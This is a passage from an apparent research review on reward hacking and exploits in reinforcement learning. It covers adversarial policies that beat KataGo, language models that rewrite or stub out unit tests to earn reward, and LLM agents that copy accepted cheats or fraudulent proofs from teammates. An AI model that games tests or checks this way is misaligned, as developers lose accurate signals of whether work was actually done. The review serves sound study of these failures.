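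The regret estimate makes sense only if both learners face the same conditions, but a designer that acts during the episode can treat them differently. This exploit therefore didn't need a flaw in the physics. Making the designer choose the forces in advance, and apply the same ones to both learners, would have prevented it.

Hiders and seekers have less reason to collude because their rewards are opposites. In PAIRED, the environment generator and the antagonist both benefit when the antagonist outscores the third agent, the protagonist. Dharna and colleagues don't say how long the favoritism took to appear, so this case isn't evidence that such exploits appear late.

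### Weaknesses that self-play left behind

An agent can also exploit its opponent's mistakes, which is ordinary competitive play and does not require a flaw in the environment. Self-play should remove these mistakes over time, because an agent that keeps making them will lose to copies of itself, but some remained in several well-known systems.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) mentions that human players found ways to exploit OpenAI's Dota 2 program, which also came from a long self-play run. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in a league that included "exploiters", agents that looked for strategies the main agents handled badly. This made the search for weaknesses part of training instead of leaving it to ordinary self-play.

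Simulated physical contests have the same problem. In 2018, Bansal and colleagues trained simulated humanoids against each other in contests such as sumo. Gleave and colleagues later trained new opponents specifically to beat these agents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that in simulated robotics, such an opponent can often win just by causing small changes in its victim's movements.

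The humanoids played below human level, so better agents might not have had this weakness. Wang and colleagues tested that possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo learned through self-play, using a method similar to AlphaGo Zero's. By the time of the attack, it had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 GPU.

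Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained an attacker against it. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It faced early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones that also searched more before each move.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed as well. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. This resembles an environment exploit because the win depends on a technicality in the scoring, but KataGo had trained under the same rules. Wang and colleagues prevented this strategy by forbidding KataGo to pass too early.

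The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found the encircling attack, usually called the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it's too late to save it.

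The attacker won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Search helped KataGo only a little. Go programs measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions they examine before each move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched version. It won 97.3% against the original version, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attackers' project website. Even at 10 million visits, KataGo lost 72% of its games.

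The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to most amateurs, even though those amateurs would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The same attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Any copy of KataGo that used this attack in self-play would have won, so the problem was more likely a lack of exploration than a lack of incentive. In self-play, both sides use the same network, and a network that evaluates a ring as safe is unlikely to spend moves surrounding one. Neither side then punishes the mistake, so training doesn't correct it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that playing only an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

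### What did the defenses achieve?

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program against the cyclic attack in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions containing the rings used in the attack, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games, even without search.

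Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo's defense and two others against newly trained opponents. The first two rows below show the original attack on the unpatched program. Each of the other rows shows the result of an attacker trained or adapted to beat a defended program.

| Program under attack | Type of attack | Program's search, in visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
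| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
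| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, from a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer-based program | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the attackers' own summary of the defenses. Both the KataGo versions and the attackers differ between rows, so the rows don't form a trend. For example, the higher win rate against the May 2024 version doesn't mean KataGo had become easier to beat since December.

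The "gift" attack exploited a new weakness, unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gave the attacker two stones in order to capture one back. The recapture was then blocked by a rule against repeating earlier board positions, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves it forbids. This attack was less effective than the cyclic ones when KataGo searched more.

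In the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each new attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the older ones. But the final attacker, trained with about a quarter of the compute used for the defended KataGo, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

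A separately trained attacker used less than 5% of that computing and did even better at 512 visits, but it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The defense therefore made some attacks harder but did not remove the weakness.

All the attackers in these nine rounds used rings, which varied in size and in what was inside them. These variations mattered little to human players but were enough to confuse KataGo. It seems to have learned to recognize particular kinds of ring but not the general rule that a ring needs a way to survive.

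The third defense used a different type of network to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. A convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, and Wu suspected that KataGo's had learned a local test for whether a group was safe, and that this test failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, a network that can directly compare distant parts of the board. It reached the level of top humans when it searched enough, but an adapted attacker still beat it 78% of the time. Even the original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

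This result makes self-play a more likely cause, but *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it may not be the only one. The paper's two networks learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. In 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the ordinary convolutional network had an "attack probability" of 70.44%, compared with 23.91% for the network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers.

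The weakness can therefore appear without self-play. Perhaps both kinds of training include too few games in which someone punishes a badly placed ring. The mixed network's improvement is also less reassuring than it looks, because Ju and colleagues tested it on a fixed set of games. Tseng and colleagues had found it relatively easy to defend against a fixed attack but much harder to defend against an attacker that could adapt.

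### Does the weakness still exist in 2026?

The attack's 56% win rate against the May 2024 version is the latest measured result for KataGo's main series, and no one appears to have published a measured test against a 2026 version. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that transformers alone won't solve the problem. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discusses circular groups as something Go programs still struggle with.

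Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that humans can now beat the best Go programs by playing dumb. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said researchers first beat strong programs with a very weak one, and people then learned to win with similarly messy play, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This sounds like the cyclic attack, although the article doesn't name it. The article reports an expert's account rather than a test, and gives no win rate or program version.

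Another human victory in 2026 had a different cause. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that in July the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game series against KataGo after losing the first game heavily. But *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) says he started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he chose an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up, then protected his lead. The cyclic attack needs no head start and works for a player far weaker than Shin.

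### When is a new strategy progress?

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Because results can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, a series of successful counter-strategies isn't necessarily progress.

Suppose one player always chooses rock. The opponent learns to choose paper, the first player switches to scissors, and the opponent then switches to rock. Each new strategy beats the previous one, but the third change only brings back rock. Comparing each strategy only with the one before it would suggest constant improvement, while testing scissors against the original rock would show that the later strategy loses to the earlier one.

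Czarnecki and colleagues asked when self-play gets stuck in such cycles and when it improves play. They compared the strategies in a game to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much strategies at that level beat each other in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, because very weak and very strong strategies leave less room for cycles.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the top, the range of skill where strategies beat each other in cycles, can be extremely wide. If each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through its moves while either side can still win, the game contains a cycle of at least $\lfloor 2^n\rfloor$ strategies. The proof numbers the strategies, and each strategy signals its number through its first moves. Once both players know whom they are facing, they look up in a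 shared table which of them should win, and play to produce that result. The table is chosen so that the wins form a cycle.

In tic-tac-toe, $n$ is about 5.58, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. In Go, players can signal through the order in which they fill their own halves of the board, which gives a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These strategies are artificial and play badly, so the proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that a learning agent will run into them.

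Whether training escapes a cycle depends largely on which opponents it uses. Czarnecki and colleagues make this precise by sorting strategies into levels. The highest level contains the strategies in the game's Nash equilibrium, which can mix several. Removing those strategies and finding the equilibrium of the rest gives the next level, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves belong to one level, because the equilibrium uses each of them a third of the time.

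If the training opponents include every strategy in a level, a new strategy that beats all of them must belong to a higher level. If some are missing, the new strategy may belong to the same level, as when an agent that trains only against rock learns paper.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on simplified versions of real games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, with about 1,000 strategies for most games. They started with a small population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. The result depended on the population's size:

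- Small populations went around in cycles.
- Larger ones improved for a while, then got stuck in cycles among better strategies.
- Above a critical size, the population reached the best strategies in almost all experiments.

The effect of population size also depended on the type of game. No population size helped in an artificial game made entirely of cycles, but a single opponent was enough in another where a stronger strategy always beat a weaker one. The experiments used a fixed list of strategies, so they didn't test how hard it is to discover a new one.

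KataGo is a problem for the spinning-top picture. Wang and colleagues point out that cycles should be rare among very strong players, yet a player that loses to amateurs beats KataGo. KataGo may be further from perfect play than its results against humans suggest, in which case the top could still be narrow. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population might uncover attacks like this automatically, although they didn't test it.

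### Did the hide-and-seek agents climb or cycle?

None of the six hide-and-seek stages brings back an earlier strategy, and the hiders' defenses build on each other. A hider that locks the ramps and the spare boxes is protected against surfing and against seekers that move ramps. Surfing also depends on ramps, so hiders still have a reason to lock them, unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, who can safely abandon an old move once the opponent changes.

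But later strategies may have made the hiders worse against some older opponents. A lone hider that spends too long locking boxes and ramps may not finish its fort, and even a seeker from the first stage could walk in. An earlier hider that built its fort immediately would do better against that seeker, although it would lose to box-surfing seekers.

A tournament between saved agents could show whether the six stages are steady improvement or partly a cycle. Hiders from each stage would play seekers from every stage in the same arenas, for 36 pairings in all. If the hiders improved steadily, the latest ones should do at least as well as earlier ones against every generation of seekers. If the latest hiders lose to some early seekers that previous hiders could beat, the sequence is partly a cycle.

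The tournament would still miss any weakness that none of the saved seekers could exploit. Researchers could look for one by freezing the final hiders and training a new seeker only against them, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. If this seeker soon found another way into the forts, there was a seventh strategy that self-play had not yet found when OpenAI stopped the run.

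## When do language models find exploits during reinforcement learning?

Language models often find exploits far sooner than the hide-and-seek agents did. The agents' box surfing appeared after roughly 570,000 full batches of play. In the experiments below, language models usually took between 25 and a few hundred training steps to find an exploit, where a step means sampling a batch of outputs and updating the model. Their training starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned a great deal about code and tests.

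### What a pretrained model changes

In most of these experiments, the model writes a solution to a programming problem and is rewarded if it passes automated tests. An exploit may be only a few lines long, such as a replacement test function that can't fail. A pretrained model can write such code before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the seekers had to learn to climb and drag before they could surf. These exploits are reward hacking in the narrow sense, because the tests pass but the problem remains unsolved.

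Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that works without a value function. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of outputs and scores each one against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for output $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one output in a group of 16 earns the reward and the rest earn nothing, its advantage is about +3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26. A rare exploit can therefore have a large effect the first time it works if the honest attempts in its group fail, but it gets no advantage if they all succeed too.

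Developers can also add a KL penalty measured from the model's starting version, not from its most recent one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it as optional. With the penalty, training tries to maximize

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the start.

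How much the penalty restrains a model depends on $\beta$. If exploits make up a share $p$ of the starting model's outputs, the smallest possible penalty for producing only exploits is $\beta\ln(1/p)$. For an exploit that starts at one in 10,000, $\ln(1/p)$ is about 9.2. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) normally set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.009, while the reward for passing the tests was 3. The comparison is rough, because GRPO rescales rewards and real systems usually apply the penalty to each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. But a penalty this small can hardly keep a model from an exploit that raises its reward. With $\beta$ at 1, the penalty would be about 9.2, which is more than the reward. The paper also includes some models trained with $\beta$ at 0.01 but doesn't report how this affected hacking.

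### An exploit that failed at first

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A solution earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the test function, although the prompt never suggested it.

Both models went through the same three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds:

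- **Steps 0 to 10:** Many outputs rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained real checks, and the model's own solutions failed them.
- **Steps 10 to 25:** The models mostly went back to writing honest solutions. Few of these passed, because the problems were too hard for them.
- **After step 25:** The models rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. This soon became the dominant strategy.

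Wu and Tang think that the models learned more about what counts as a passing output by making honest attempts in the middle phase. It's also possible that a few outputs with print statements turned up by chance and training reinforced them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Wu and Tang's experiments show that the return to cheating depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. On easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving problems and never went back to rewriting tests, while Llama solved fewer problems and did go back. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and both models returned to cheating sooner when the limit was lower. Similarly, the seekers in hide-and-seek had little reason to surf on boxes as long as they could use unlocked ramps.

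### A few cheating examples before training

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how much a model's earlier training matters. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave models a puzzle that involves combining a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. One file holds the puzzle and another holds the test. A model can solve the puzzle, change the numbers or the target to make it easy, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

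When the team applied reinforcement learning directly, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzle. The team then took the models that hadn't cheated and first fine-tuned them to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The team kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, so about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) were cheats.

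The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but most learned to do it within 100 steps. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, raising the share of cheats from 5% to 10% or 20% made three small models start cheating earlier.

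The examples may also have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the examples, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The models also differ in size, which could explain some or all of this difference.

Other results support a link between reinforcement learning and hacking, but not a universal one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models built on the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitation, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%, though their later training also differed in other ways. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26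 types of exploit and had more trouble than expected using reinforcement learning to train models to hack. Its results suggest that Qwen 3 models may not carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another.

### Signs that come before onset

A model that rarely cheats may already have learned about a loophole. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with incomplete tests and three known loopholes. One let a solution return an object that counted as equal to any expected answer.

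Throughout training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what would make the tests accept a wrong one. Two other language models graded the answers. The model's scores crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27 for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting the test results, and step 103 for explaining exploits. The onset of hacking came at about step 164, when at least 25% of outputs were hacks in two consecutive checks.

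These scores helped predict later hacking even when the model rarely hacked. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, the rate twenty steps later was about 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores.

At about step 180, when 40% of outputs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to a reward based on complete tests. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the model's scores on the questions barely changed. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The better reward had changed the model's behavior without removing most of what it had learned about the loopholes.

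### Does a rare exploit take longer to spread?

The simplest way to predict when a model will find an exploit would be to measure how often the starting model produces it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this idea by planting artificial exploits. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden extra reward for including a particular word. Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with different words.

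| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Rarer words took longer, but the model included even "Tuesday" in 47.7% of stories by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for reinforcement learning to find, but the experiment didn't test very rare ones. A word that appears in 0.16% of stories would show up in about one in five batches of 128, which is frequent compared with something that happens once in a million outputs. The three lowest shares also match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, so the true rates are uncertain.

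The difficulty of the main task also affected how quickly the exploit spread. In another series, the model had to follow several writing rules and got hidden reward for using the word "silver". When it earned credit for the rules only by following all of them, which it could almost never do, the word appeared in half of outputs after 38 steps. This took about 50 steps when the task was so easy that the model already got full marks. It took 77 steps when the model could gradually improve at following seven rules, because training also reinforced progress on the real task, as it did with Phi on the easier LeetCode problems.

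### How SimHack predicts onset

Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of sampled outputs are hacks. They found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate can reach onset later than one with a lower rate, so other factors can outweigh the effect of the initial rate. This is consistent with Prime Intellect's result, because Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word, while Deng and colleagues also compared different models and training settings.

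They therefore built a simulator, SimHack, that predicts onset for a planned run from its starting model, the order of its problems and its settings. Together these make up a training recipe. SimHack doesn't simulate the model's billions of weights. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities that an output will be correct, a hack or something else. A prediction works as follows:

1. The researchers sample outputs from the starting model, up to 1,024 per problem, to estimate the initial probabilities.
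2. SimHack draws a simulated batch of outputs from these probabilities, following the recipe's order of problems.
3. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch, because learning to cheat on one problem can make a model more likely to cheat on others.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the end of the planned run. It simulates 100 runs to get a range of possible onsets.

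In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1}\propto a(B_t)\odot S_t+b(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities at step $t$ and $B_t$ is the simulated batch. The factor $a$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $b$ adds new ones. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. SimHack learns both effects from a small number of real runs, called reference runs.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter model. The loophole let a model supply its own test function. They trained the larger model ten times with each of eight recipes. SimHack's predicted median onset differed from the real median by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the same recipe to predict the other five gave an average error of 23.5%.

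SimHack's average error of 11.3% includes one recipe where both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never became dominant in those runs. When that happened, the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error would be about 12.9%, still roughly half the average for the five real runs.

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model took about 49, so SimHack uses less compute than training the larger model when a developer compares three or more recipes. The researchers used SimHack to choose four orderings of the same problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Hacking began earlier when training started with the easiest problems than it did with many of the other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is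 because the hard problems are left for the end, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. Sampling more outputs per problem also tended to make hacking begin earlier, since rare hacks had more chances to appear.

### Where prediction fails

SimHack needs reference runs in which researchers can already recognize the exploit. They can use it to estimate when a known loophole will take over, but not to find a new one. For example, nobody at OpenAI could have labeled games as box surfing before 2019, so they couldn't have fit such a simulator to it.

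SimHack's errors were also uneven. The predicted median was off by about 19% for a recipe with 32 outputs per problem and by 18% when the problems most prone to hacking came last. A cautious developer might care more about early onset, the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking. SimHack predicted this step only slightly better than five real runs did, with an average loss of 7.9% against 8.3%.

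Estimating the chance of a rare exploit directly is hard. EleutherAI tried fine-tuning a copy of a model on exploits, using the copy's reasoning to prompt the original to exploit more often, and then correcting statistically for the prompting. Early in training, this method still underestimated exploit rates by orders of magnitude.

### Can long training go beyond the starting model?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing outputs more likely, sampling the starting model enough times should reveal every exploit that training could reach. Researchers have debated this premise mostly for mathematics and programming, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

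Training can raise a model's pass@1, the share of problems it solves in one attempt, while lowering its pass@256, the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a starting model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training makes it solve 60% of problems every time and the rest never, pass@1 rises to 60% and pass@256 falls to 60%.

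Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, they also read the starting model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24. They concluded that training made models better at producing solutions they could already find, but didn't give them new ways of reasoning.

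Yue and colleagues found that models' "reasoning boundaries" shrank, but they tested models that others had released, so their results don't settle what much longer training could do. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged training can expand these boundaries, enabling models to solve some problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling.

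Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied the question with a small model whose pretraining they controlled completely. The model learned rules for replacing strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". These rules shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter. On harder problems, the full list of steps exceeded its 256-token limit, so it had to find shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a".

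On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. For about the first 5,000 updates, it mainly got better at the individual rules. It then used the shortcuts more often, and by about 12,500 updates it used them more than the rules.

The reward checked the format and the final letter but not whether each replacement was valid. The model could have earned reward with invalid shortcuts, but it mostly learned valid ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues think this is because GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, and the failures contained more invalid steps. A model trained only to imitate its own successes learned many more invalid shortcuts.

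A similar effect appeared in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, after it was taught to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. On four levels too long for step-by-step solutions, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems in 16 attempts. The starting version rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts.

These results are consistent with the mathematical objection to the idea that training creates new abilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that training on a model's own outputs can't reinforce something whose probability is exactly zero. But a model that fails in all of about 33,000 attempts could still have a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt, and training can raise that chance indirectly. For example, a solution that needs five shortcuts, each with a 1% chance, appears once in 10 billion attempts, but it appears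 in 59% of attempts if easier problems teach the model to use each shortcut 90% of the time.

The starting model still needs the right simpler skills. When Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained the small model on the same number of shortening steps but with fewer in a row, it didn't develop the same shortcuts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities out of simpler ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher success with both one attempt and 256, but its method includes guidance from a teacher on problems the model can't solve, so the gains didn't come entirely from the model's own exploration.

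Yue and colleagues may therefore have found a limit of the models they tested rather than a general one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that training mostly sharpens skills the model already has, but may produce new behavior on problems just beyond its current ability.

Searching a starting model's outputs can therefore miss exploits that the model would later assemble during training. Box surfing was this kind of exploit, because it combined climbing ramps, grabbing boxes and pushing, which the seekers could already do. The exploits in the coding experiments were much simpler. Replacing a test function or changing a target number takes one short edit, so the early onset of these exploits is weak evidence of how long a language model would need to find one with many steps.

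### How cheating spreads between agents

Language models can also learn an exploit without further training, from text in their context. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that played a long series of games with their weights fixed and could see their earlier attempts. Three of the models often needed several games to find a hack, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

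The same thing can happen when agents read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code just to satisfy them. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

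When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, where each agent could open a file showing its teammates' code from the previous round. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams whose instructions left the sentence out, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

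In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, since cheats would have accumulated on problems that invited cheating anyway. When Vaid controlled what the file contained, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected some other models, but not all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

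Agents seem to copy a cheat both because the "accepted" label makes it seem allowed and because the code shows them how. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbors' code from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of unplanted agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share three rounds later was 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared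 with 2% for agents with none. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

A team at Google DeepMind saw cheating spread through a group of 100 agents that were trying to prove mathematical statements. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library. Agents searching the library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs and learned to copy them. Of the agents, 9% exploited the flaw outright, 5% did so after first refusing, 24% reported it, and 62% never noticed it.

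Vaid's agents all had fixed weights, so they were copying within a task, not learning through weight updates as the hide-and-seek agents did. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

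Copied cheats could still have a lasting effect if developers later trained a model on the agents' accepted work. *Countdown-Code* shows how this might happen. Its models learned from o4-mini's cheats because those cheats had passed the test. OpenAI has said that it trained an internal model while agents could leave messages for later runs. According to Turing Post, it has not said whether runs that used those messages contributed to later weight updates.

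## Do the stages show that longer training will find more loopholes?

Box surfing suggests an argument about what researchers can conclude when a training run seems to have finished:

1. After about 110 million games, the agents' behavior looked settled, and OpenAI expected no new strategies.
2. OpenAI kept the reward the same.
3. After another 270 million games, the seekers were using an exploit that the designers had not foreseen.
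4. So settled behavior is weak evidence that no exploit is within the agents' reach.

The conclusion is only that a quiet period is a poor reason to rule out a late exploit, not that most training runs will have one. A much stronger claim is that agents trained for long enough will find any loophole that raises their reward. Dharna and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that a system that can achieve its goal by reaching outside its intended sandbox "will do so".

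Behavior looked settled to the researchers, but they may have been watching for new strategies while the hiders were still getting better at locking ramps. That improvement would have slowly increased the seekers' incentive to surf.

### How much does a quiet period show?

One case is enough to show that agents can still find new exploits after their behavior has settled. The longer exploits usually take to appear, the weaker settled behavior is as evidence that none remain.

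Suppose that an exploit exists and that every further game has the same small chance of being the one where it takes hold, so that this takes $M$ games on average. The chance of seeing nothing new for $t$ games is then $e^{-t/M}$. If there is no exploit, seeing nothing new is certain. A researcher who began by thinking an exploit as likely as not should now believe in it with probability

$$P(\text{exploit}\mid\text{quiet for }t\text{ games})=\frac{e^{-t/M}}{1+e^{-t/M}}$$

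The table compares two values of $M$. Ramp defense appeared 10 million games after ramp use, and box surfing appeared 270 million games after ramp defense.

| Games without a new strategy | Chance that an exploit remains, if $M$ is 10 million | Chance that an exploit remains, if $M$ is 270 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 27% | 49% |
| 40 million | 2% | 46% |
| 270 million | Less than 0.1% | 27% |
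| 810 million | Less than 0.1% | 5% |

The same 40 million games without a discovery would almost rule out a loophole that agents tend to find quickly, but would be only weak evidence against one that takes them much longer. Researchers usually don't know $M$, and estimates based on the pace of earlier stages can be misleading. After the hiders learned to counter ramps in 10 million games, a researcher could reasonably have expected the seekers to respond about as quickly.

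The calculation is rough, because the chance of discovery probably changes as agents learn and each value of $M$ comes from a single interval in one experiment. It still supports the modest claim as long as slow discoveries like surfing aren't extremely rare.

### The agents started from random weights

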